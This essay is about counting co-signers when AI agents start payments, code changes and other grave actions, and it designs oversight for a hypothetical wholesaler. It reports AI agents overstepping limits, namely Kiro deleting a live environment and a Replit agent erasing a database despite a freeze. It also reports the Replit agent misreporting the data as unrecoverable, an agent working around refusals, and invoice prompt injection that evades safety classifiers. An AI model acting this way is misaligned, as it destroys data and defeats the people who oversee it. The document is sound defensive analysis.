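Temporary permissions should also expire automatically unless both sides renew them. If Axie DAO's permission had expired in December 2021, the attacker who got into Sky Mavis the following March would have controlled four validators and needed a fifth. A permission may expire while somebody still needs it, but renewing it takes a few minutes.

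## Who counts as the second person when an AI starts the action?

Ronin had five signatures, but one company's systems could produce all of them. People can be miscounted in a similar way when an employee works through an AI agent. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to update a supplier's bank details. The agent finds a new account number in an email, prepares the change and asks for approval, and the clerk approves it. The log shows one party proposing the change and another approving it, but only one person took part.

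Whether the clerk and the agent count as two parties depends on what goes wrong. She knows what she asked for, so she can notice if the agent edits the wrong supplier. But she can't check herself. If she wants to divert the supplier's money to a friend, she can tell the agent to enter the friend's account number and then approve the change.

| What goes wrong | Does the clerk's approval help? | Does a colleague's approval help? |
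|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands the clerk | Yes, because she knows what she wanted | Only if the colleague can see what she asked for |
| A forged email misleads the agent | Yes, if she confirms the number with the supplier | Yes, if the colleague confirms it |
| The clerk asks for the wrong thing by mistake | Rarely | Yes, if the colleague knows the work |
| The clerk is dishonest | No | Yes, unless they collude |
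| An intruder controls the clerk's account | No | Yes, unless the intruder controls both accounts |

### How software companies count

GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, doesn't count the person who gave the agent the job as the second person. Programmers propose changes through pull requests, and many projects require someone other than the author to approve each one. GitHub's Copilot agent can write a pull request on a person's instructions, but according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve the change. Without this rule, a programmer could get around the ban on approving their own code by having Copilot write it.

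In September 2026 GitHub began to let project administrators count an approval from Copilot, its AI code reviewer, towards the number of approvals a change requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, for instance allowing Copilot to approve documentation but not payment code. If somebody changes the code after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

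The announcement lists no exception for code that Copilot wrote. If there is none, a project that requires one approval could accept a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. The only person involved might then be the one who asked Copilot for the change, and GitHub would not have counted that person's approval.

Stripe, a payment processor, treats an AI agent and the person approving its actions as separate parties. Software connects to Stripe with a key, which works like a password, and a business can tag a key as belonging to an agent. By default, refunds, payouts and several other actions attempted with an agent's key wait for a person's approval. Stripe does not let users approve their own requests, so a business with only one user could not normally have a two-party rule. Stripe makes an exception for requests from agents because, according to its *Set up two-party approvals*,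 the agent's key is "an independent actor" from the administrator.

This makes sense for a sole trader, who has no colleague to ask and no reason to steal from their own business. The approval protects the trader from the agent's mistakes. In a larger company, an administrator who also directs the agent could have it request a payout and then approve the payout personally. Stripe lets a business name the reviewers for each rule, so the company can avoid this by choosing reviewers who neither direct the agent nor have access to its key.

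### The outage at Amazon

The Financial Times reported that an AI tool caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. Kiro deleted the system's environment and rebuilt it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, with the same permissions, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that such a change would normally require.

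Amazon blames user error, saying that someone set up an access role wrongly and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The Financial Times reported a second incident, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in another part of Amazon.

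Both accounts of the cause can be right. The permissions were too broad, and nobody else had to agree before Kiro used them. Kiro's usual request for authorisation would not have added a second person, because it goes to the engineer using the tool. AWS has since required peer review for access to production, its live systems, so a second engineer now has to take part.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on changes they made with AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both the report and Amazon's denial that it required this. Amazon later called reports of new approval requirements false, and said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial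 Times had seen two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes as a factor. The deletion doesn't show whether the first version was right or whether Amazon ever adopted the rule.

In the one outage that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A rule that applied only to actions started by an AI would not have covered this, because the engineer carried out the action. The rule that the Financial Times reported covered the wider category of AI-assisted changes, but it would have depended on engineers disclosing that they had used AI, and an engineer could have kept quiet to avoid the extra review.

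### Two natural persons under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives one of the clearest legal answers. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a street camera's footage with a police watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two natural persons (humans, not companies) have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so the system does not count as one of the two. Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight* reproduces this text, which also requires both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

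Under the Act's preamble, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and the two can work for different organisations. The preamble also suggests that recording their separate checks automatically in the system's logs may be enough. The word "separately" would mean little if the second officer saw the first officer's answer before looking at the faces. Even if neither sees the other's answer, both start with the candidate the software has chosen, so each may be inclined to see a resemblance.

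The two-person rule starts to matter when software identifies someone. It does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates, because Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) excludes them from this category. According to the European Commission's service desk for the Act, software that police use to follow an unidentified person through crime scene footage also falls outside the category, as long as it does not match the person against an external database.

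The requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. A police force can't exempt itself, because the exception has to come from the law.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending EU law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for this kind of system to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

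The table shows how few people each arrangement can involve.

| Arrangement | Can the person who asked for or ran it approve? | Can an AI approve? | Fewest people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot writes code, one approval required, default settings | No | No | 2 |
| The same, with Copilot's approvals switched on | No | Yes | 1, if Copilot may approve its own code |
| An agent requests a payout, account with one administrator | Yes | No | 1 |
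| AWS in December 2025, as the Financial Times reported it | No approval needed | No approval needed | 1 |
| Biometric match under Article 14(5) | Yes, as one of the two | No | 2 |

### Human action in nuclear use

American law on AI and nuclear weapons requires human action but does not specify how many people must act. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which reproduces the relevant part of the defence authorisation act for 2025, states that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. The requirement for two officers to turn the keys comes from the military's own rules.

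The same section says that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities. An AI that could forge a convincing order might deceive every launch crew.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework on AI in national security went further. According to Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, it banned using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use, and allowed no waivers. The ban therefore also covered the people who advise the President and interpret the warnings. But the framework is executive policy, so a later president can replace it without Congress.

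A Senate bill from March 2026 would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office explains that the decision should remain solely with the Commander in Chief. The bill would preserve the President's sole authority without requiring a second person to approve the decision. Congress often makes rules of this kind in the annual defence bill, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The Senate had not advanced that version when Congress adjourned at the end of September.

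For autonomous weapons in general, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that this does not mean manual control. A person can assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself. Someone may therefore count as the human decision-maker for a strike without having seen the target.

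### Volume and the written case

An AI initiator can act far faster than an employee, which weakens rules based on the size of each action. Suppose a company requires approval for refunds above $500. An agent that issues 100 refunds of $499 will pay out $49,900 without anybody's approval. It may have misread the refund policy and applied its mistake to everyone, with no intent to evade the rule. A dishonest employee could split payments too, but would need more time and would be easier to notice. Stripe lets businesses require approval when the number of requests in a given period passes a limit, which addresses this problem better than a limit on each amount.

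The agent also writes the explanation that the co-signer reads. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation, without knowing whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

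Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them another 4.6 points. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI for about eight hours and seen what it would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

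The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per message on average and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. A company could therefore weaken an agent's advantage by limiting the length of its requests. The agent would still be persuasive, though, since the restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in the world.

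The participants were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the persuader had made things up. A co-signer who judges a request by how convincing it sounds may be no better at spotting false claims.

Unlike co-signers, the participants in these experiments were giving opinions on public policy, where there is often no right answer, and they had no duty to refuse. A co-signer can check an account number against the supplier's contract, and no argument will change what the contract contains. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but similar fading would help little with co-signing because a payment goes out as soon as the co-signer approves it.

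### A second opinion from the same model

Co-signers may also use AI to help them check. If the co-signer's assistant runs on the same model as the agent, the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the agent misreads 100 invoices. An assistant that misreads 2% of invoices, independently of the agent, would miss about two of those errors. An assistant that runs on the same model and repeats 60% of the agent's misreadings would miss 60. With either assistant, the co-signer would see two systems agree and could not tell from that alone how reliable the agreement was.

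An attacker can hide text in an invoice to make the agent change the payee. If the co-signer's assistant runs on a similar model, the same text may well make it report that the payee is correct. Buying the assistant from a different company does not guarantee a different model, because many companies build their products on the same few models. For facts such as an account number, the co-signer is better off with a simple program that compares the number with a list the agent can't edit.

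### When the colleague is fake

AI can also imitate the people whose word a signer relies on. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee was suspicious of a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, that asked for a secret transaction. The employee stopped doubting it after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

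People planned this fraud and used AI as a disguise. But the call imitated what a two-person rule is supposed to provide, which is other people who have seen the request and agree with it. The employee was right to want more evidence than a message, but the fraudsters controlled the extra evidence too. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed them.

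An AI agent that works inside an employee's browser, with the employee's logins, may be able to press the approve button itself, without imitating a colleague's face. The record would then show that a person had approved the request, even though nobody had read it. A company can prevent this by requiring approvals on a separate device that the agent cannot access.

### The case for counting the agent

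Companies can also monitor and test an agent in ways they can't with an employee. They can record every document the agent opens and every command it runs. Testers can give it the same request twice and change only the name or rank of the person asking, whereas an employee would remember the first request. They can also run thousands of tests before the agent handles real money. If it makes no dangerous requests in *n* independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of dangerous requests is below about 3/*n*, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests.

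That limit still allows up to ten dangerous requests in every 10,000. It also applies only to requests like those in the tests, and an attacker will look for cases the testers left out. An update to the model can make the old results unreliable. Every copy of the agent also has the same flaws, whereas one dishonest clerk doesn't make the rest of the office dishonest.

These advantages are a good argument for using AI as a reviewer. A tested reviewer that doesn't get tired may catch more than a person who approves nearly everything, and a clerk can't bribe it or ask it for a favour. Even so, the FDA does not let a machine replace the human checker in medicine factories.

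The administrator who switched on Copilot's approvals can also widen the range of files it may approve. If the same administrator proposes a change to one of those files, the AI's approval may still catch a mistake, but it adds no protection against that person's dishonesty. To guard against insiders, a company should therefore treat an AI's approval as coming from whoever can change its settings, just as Ronin's four validators should count as one company.

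## What would a co-signing rule for AI actions look like?

If only people can co-sign, a company has to ration their time. A hypothetical food wholesaler's AI agents might start 3,000 actions a day, nearly all of them routine, such as updating stock counts and answering customers. The company requires two people to sign each action it considers grave before it takes effect: payments above $50,000, changes to a supplier's bank details, deletions of records that have no backup, and software releases to its warehouses. The agents start about 12 of these a day.

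The agents do not decide which actions go on the co-signing list. This follows *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026), in which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guide on 1 May with agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

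### What the signers see

Suppose an AI agent asks to pay $180,000 to a dairy. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, prepares the page that the signers read. It takes the amount and account number from the payment system, and the rest of the page from the dairy's contract, the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. If the account number differs from the one in the contract, the page shows both. This design follows the independent double check used in hospitals.

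An agent's own account can be badly wrong. The UT Austin lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe how an agent on the programming platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then claimed the data was unrecoverable, but a restore worked.

Accurate records can also mislead signers who see only the last step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note hidden in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people catch requests like this. Each of 80 volunteers used one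 of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them forbidden.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
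| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The combined statement may have helped further, but the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. The study had only 20 unpaid people per display, and forbidden requests were far more common than they would be at work. Even so, the wholesaler has good reason to show signers the original instruction, the exact action and its effect given the earlier steps, with links to the records.

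It is less clear when the signer should see the agent's own explanation. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends including the agent's reasoning in each request so that reviewers can decide quickly. Because AI systems can be persuasive, the wholesaler shows the explanation only after the signer has recorded a provisional decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this pre-commitment and recommend it because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen.

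The signers don't see each other's answers, and each checks a source outside the approval page. For a payment to a dairy, one signer phones the dairy on the number in its contract, and the other asks the warehouse whether the goods arrived. Using different sources makes them less likely to miss the same thing, though catching a false account number may still depend on one person making the call properly.

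### What the signature covers

Each signature at the wholesaler covers one exact request, as a Qualified Person's certificate covers a single batch of medicine. A program calculates a digital fingerprint from the payee, account, amount and date, and the signers approve that fingerprint. The payment system recalculates the fingerprint just before paying, and would refuse the payment if one digit of the account number had changed.

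The system must also check that circumstances haven't changed since the approval. For example, the purchase order should still be open and the invoice unpaid. In the UT Austin slides, any such change cancels the approval and the agent has to prepare a new request. Each approval also works only once, so nobody can reuse it to pay the same bill twice.

A looser kind of approval suits repeated small payments. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a payroll agent at the company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources decides which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. One approval covers many payments, but a wrong salary within the limits would go through. The wholesaler uses this method only for routine payments.

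### Who signs, and with what

The wholesaler extends banks' maker-checker rule to everyone who could be approving their own work through an agent. The requester, the person the agent is working for, can't sign. Neither can anyone who can change the agent's instructions or anyone whose pay the requester decides. The system identifies these people from a register of agents and their owners that the agents can't edit. If an agent acts on a schedule, its owner counts as the requester.

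After the agent submits the request, a computer then draws two signers from 20 qualified employees, as the researchers in Gujarat drew auditors for factories. Because the draw comes after the request, nobody can wait for a friendly pair. A dishonest requester among the 20 would need two accomplices, and the chance of drawing both is 1 in 171. But if only five employees can judge a software release, there are only ten possible pairs, and the company should train more people before it relies on the draw.

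Each signer has a small device that holds a signing key and shows the payee, account and amount in plain words. The agents have no connection to these devices. The wholesaler based this on SWIFT's requirement for a second login factor, but requires the device for every grave action, so an intruder can't use a session that a signer has left open.

The agents also have no password that could complete a grave action, and the payment system requires two valid signatures. On Replit, by contrast, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credentials for the live database still worked. ASD similarly advises that agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

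### Refusals, deadlines and emergencies

One refusal stops the request. Signers must refuse anything they can't verify, a duty modelled on American Airlines' rule for first officers. Refusals go to the internal audit team, which is outside the requester's department. Managers never see how many requests each signer refuses or how long each review takes.

The agent must not be able to get round a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. At the wholesaler, a refusal therefore covers the outcome as well as the request. If a signer refuses a payment to an account, the system blocks every agent from paying that account until the audit team has investigated.

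Refusals will also delay legitimate business. Hossain's reviewers refused about 14% of legitimate requests even with the best display. At that rate, two independent signers would together block about 26%, or three of the wholesaler's 12 a day. Many of these refusals will be due to a missing document. The audit team can then send the request to a new pair, who see the earlier refusal and the reason for it.

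After the second signature, the action waits for an hour, during which either signer or the audit team can cancel it. The system also notifies the dairy during that hour, at the address in its contract, that a payment is about to go to a new account. The quarantine of medicines and the delay on a lone missile-launch vote similarly give people time to object.

The approval then lapses if the action hasn't run within 15 minutes, the period in the UT Austin slides. At Ronin, the thieves got their fifth signature through a permission with no expiry date. Unanswered requests also lapse. IMDA suggests denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable, while AWS recommends passing the request to other reviewers or falling back on a safe default.

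Some emergencies can't wait for two people. If the website starts leaking customers' addresses at three in the morning, one signer may approve a step from a short list of actions that limit harm and are easy to undo, such as taking the site offline. Payments are never on that list, and an agent can't declare an emergency. This follows the Air Force, which allows a narrow exception and requires the unit to report it. The system automatically records each emergency approval, an idea taken from NIST, and the audit team reviews it the next working day.

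### Testing the signers

The wholesaler borrows seeded tests from airport screening. Its audit team plants two bad requests a day among the 12 real ones, and the payment system discards them even if both signers approve. In a month of 20 working days, that makes 40 planted requests and 240 real ones, a ratio of one to six, which is close to the ratio in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

A planted request counts as caught if either signer refuses it. If the signers catch fewer than 90% of planted requests in a month, the company suspends the rule. During the suspension, the agents cannot start grave actions, and staff carry them out under the company's ordinary controls until the signers pass a new set of tests.

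Luck affects the monthly result. Signers who catch 94.5% of bad requests on average will still fall below 90% in about 7% of months, while signers who catch 75% will fall below it in 98% of months. With only ten tests a month, the company would detect the weaker signers in only about three months out of four.

Each signer sees only about four planted requests a month, too few to judge anyone individually. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of work or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in appraisals. Signers who fear that might refuse every doubtful request, so the wholesaler reports only the combined figure to managers.

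### Hours and catch rates

If two signers each spend 30 minutes on every grave action, 12 such actions a day take 12 hours of work. Split among the 20 signers, that is 36 minutes each, and the planted requests add six more minutes. If the list grew to 300 actions a day, the work would take 300 hours, or eight hours a day for 38 people. If the company still allowed only 12 hours, each signer would have 72 seconds per request.

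The catch rate depends on how good each signer is and how much their mistakes overlap. The table uses the formulas for dependence that nuclear engineers developed.

| Each signer catches | Both together, if independent | Moderate dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 25% | 24% | 19% |
| 45% (Hossain's shortest display) | 70% | 66% | 57% |
| 76% (Hossain's best display) | 94% | 92% | 85% |
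| 90% (assumed) | 99% | 98% | 94.5% |

If signers performed like Anthropic's testers, about three in four bad requests would get both signatures and go through. One signer with Hossain's best display would catch more than two independent signers with the shortest display, in half the staff time. For two signers to catch 90% together, each would have to catch about 73% alone if their errors were moderately dependent, and 83% if they were highly dependent. The company should therefore improve the page before it adds a third signer.

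### What governments and researchers proposed in 2026

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out priorities for AI safety research, has a companion report on managing agents. The report argues that people can't approve every step an agent takes, so organisations should match oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People would approve some actions in advance, watch others as they happen, and review others in batches or with help from AI.

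Bengio and colleagues also favour graduated autonomy, which means relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works well for common actions but slowly for grave ones. The wholesaler's agents start about 3,000 grave actions in a working year of 250 days. If none turned out bad, the company could be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad actions was below about one in 1,000, which still allows three a year. The companion report also leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent might behave well until the company relaxed the rule.

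For high-stakes actions, ASD recommends a person's approval in addition to agreement among several agents. This adds one person to a group of agents that may share the same flaws, whereas the wholesaler's rule adds a second person. ASD (2026) is stricter about private use, advising individuals in August to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve what the agents do.

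Another Australian agency, the Digital Transformation Agency, gives an example of weaker oversight in its *Agentic AI addendum introduction*. Government systems could run by themselves while people observe and intervene when needed. This resembles the monitoring pilot's job and may suit the wholesaler's stock counts, but a large payment could go through before the observer reacts.

Mitchell and colleagues focus on the approvers. They recommend separating roles, so that nobody approves work they benefit from, and rotating people between tasks, in this case to prevent fatigue rather than collusion. They also want people to keep practising the underlying work without AI, because operators lose the skills they need to step in when a machine does most of the job. At the wholesaler, each signer could prepare a few supplier payments by hand every month. They draw on research in related fields for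 these recommendations and call for studies of how well such measures work with agents.

### If software reviews better than people

In Anthropic's test, software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. This is a good argument against requiring signatures for routine actions, which the wholesaler already lets run without them. It applies less well to the actions that do need signatures, because Anthropic's testers saw many short prompts in a session and had nothing of their own at risk. The wholesaler's signers see one or two requests a day, with half an hour and independent records for each.

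Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that the classifier beats constant approval prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of the results. He doubts that any version of the classifier could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running tests. When Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with examples designed to defeat it, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

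The rule's value to the wholesaler depends on how many of the software's misses the signers catch. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of such misses. At that rate, 12 hours of signing work a day would cut the share of bad requests that get through from 11% to 10.4%. Signers who caught half of the misses would cut it to 5.5%. The audit team should therefore plant bad requests that the software has already approved. If the signers can't catch those, the objection is right, and the rule will be suspended under the 90% threshold within a month or so.

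### If signers can't judge the action

Suppose an agent writes 4,000 lines of code for the warehouse system. Two signers can't work out in half an hour whether the code is safe, so their signatures would mean little. The company could instead install the code in one warehouse, compare its stock counts with a manual count for a day, and then ask the signers whether the results justify installing it everywhere. FDA similarly suggested testing the rinse water from an automatic cleaning machine.

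Some actions can't be split up or tried out first, and an agent shouldn't start one if nobody at the company understands it well enough to refuse it for a good reason. Better displays also have limits. When the problem depended on links between several earlier steps, Hossain's reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with the best display, the same number as with the plain log.

This objection will probably get stronger as agents take on work that no employee has ever done. Signers who can't judge the content can still phone the requester to confirm that a real person asked for the action. That five-minute call protects the company from a stolen account, but it doesn't count as a review.

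### If the signature gives false comfort

Requiring two signatures can lead to the same overcompensation that Sagan warned about with extra guards. For example, managers may give agents more power because two people will look at the result.

The wholesaler can reduce the danger by printing the latest test result beside the signatures, for example "signers caught 37 of 40 planted errors last month". A manager who reads this knows that some errors get through. But the figure covers only the kinds of error the audit team thought to plant, so signers may miss a larger share of real errors.

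Approvals can also mislead the people who train the agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat each approval as a sign of success, training may reward agents for confident, easily skimmed requests that tired people approve. The wholesaler therefore doesn't let its supplier train on the signers' approvals.

### Software checks everything and people sign little

The best design for the wholesaler probably combines the two. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which fixed rules block forbidden actions, other rules let low-risk actions through, and people decide the rest. The wholesaler adds a classifier that checks all 3,000 actions. If it flags 1% of the routine ones, one employee can review those 30 in two and a half hours at five minutes each. The 12 grave actions go to two signers even if the classifier doesn't flag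 them, and the signers don't see its result until they have decided. Including the planted requests, review takes 16.5 working hours a day, compared with 3,000 if two people spent half an hour each on every action.

If the classifier works well, the signers will rarely see a real bad request. Suppose one grave request in 500 is bad, or six a year. If the classifier stops 89% of them, only about one will reach the signers every 18 months. Nearly every bad request they see will be one the audit team planted, so without these tests they would have almost no practice in spotting them.

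The classifier also makes each bad request that signers stop more expensive. Signing and testing take 14 hours a day, or 3,500 hours a year, which cost $210,000 at $60 an hour. Without the classifier, signers who catch 94.5% of bad requests would stop 5.7 a year, at about $37,000 each. With it, they would stop 0.62 a year, at about $337,000 each, even if they caught 94.5% of the requests it missed. On these invented figures, two signatures on a $50,000 payment cost more than they save once the classifier is in place, and the company should reserve them for actions that could cost it several hundred thousand dollars or more. The calculation leaves out bad requests that dishonest employees never submit because two strangers would have to sign them, which the planted tests can't measure.
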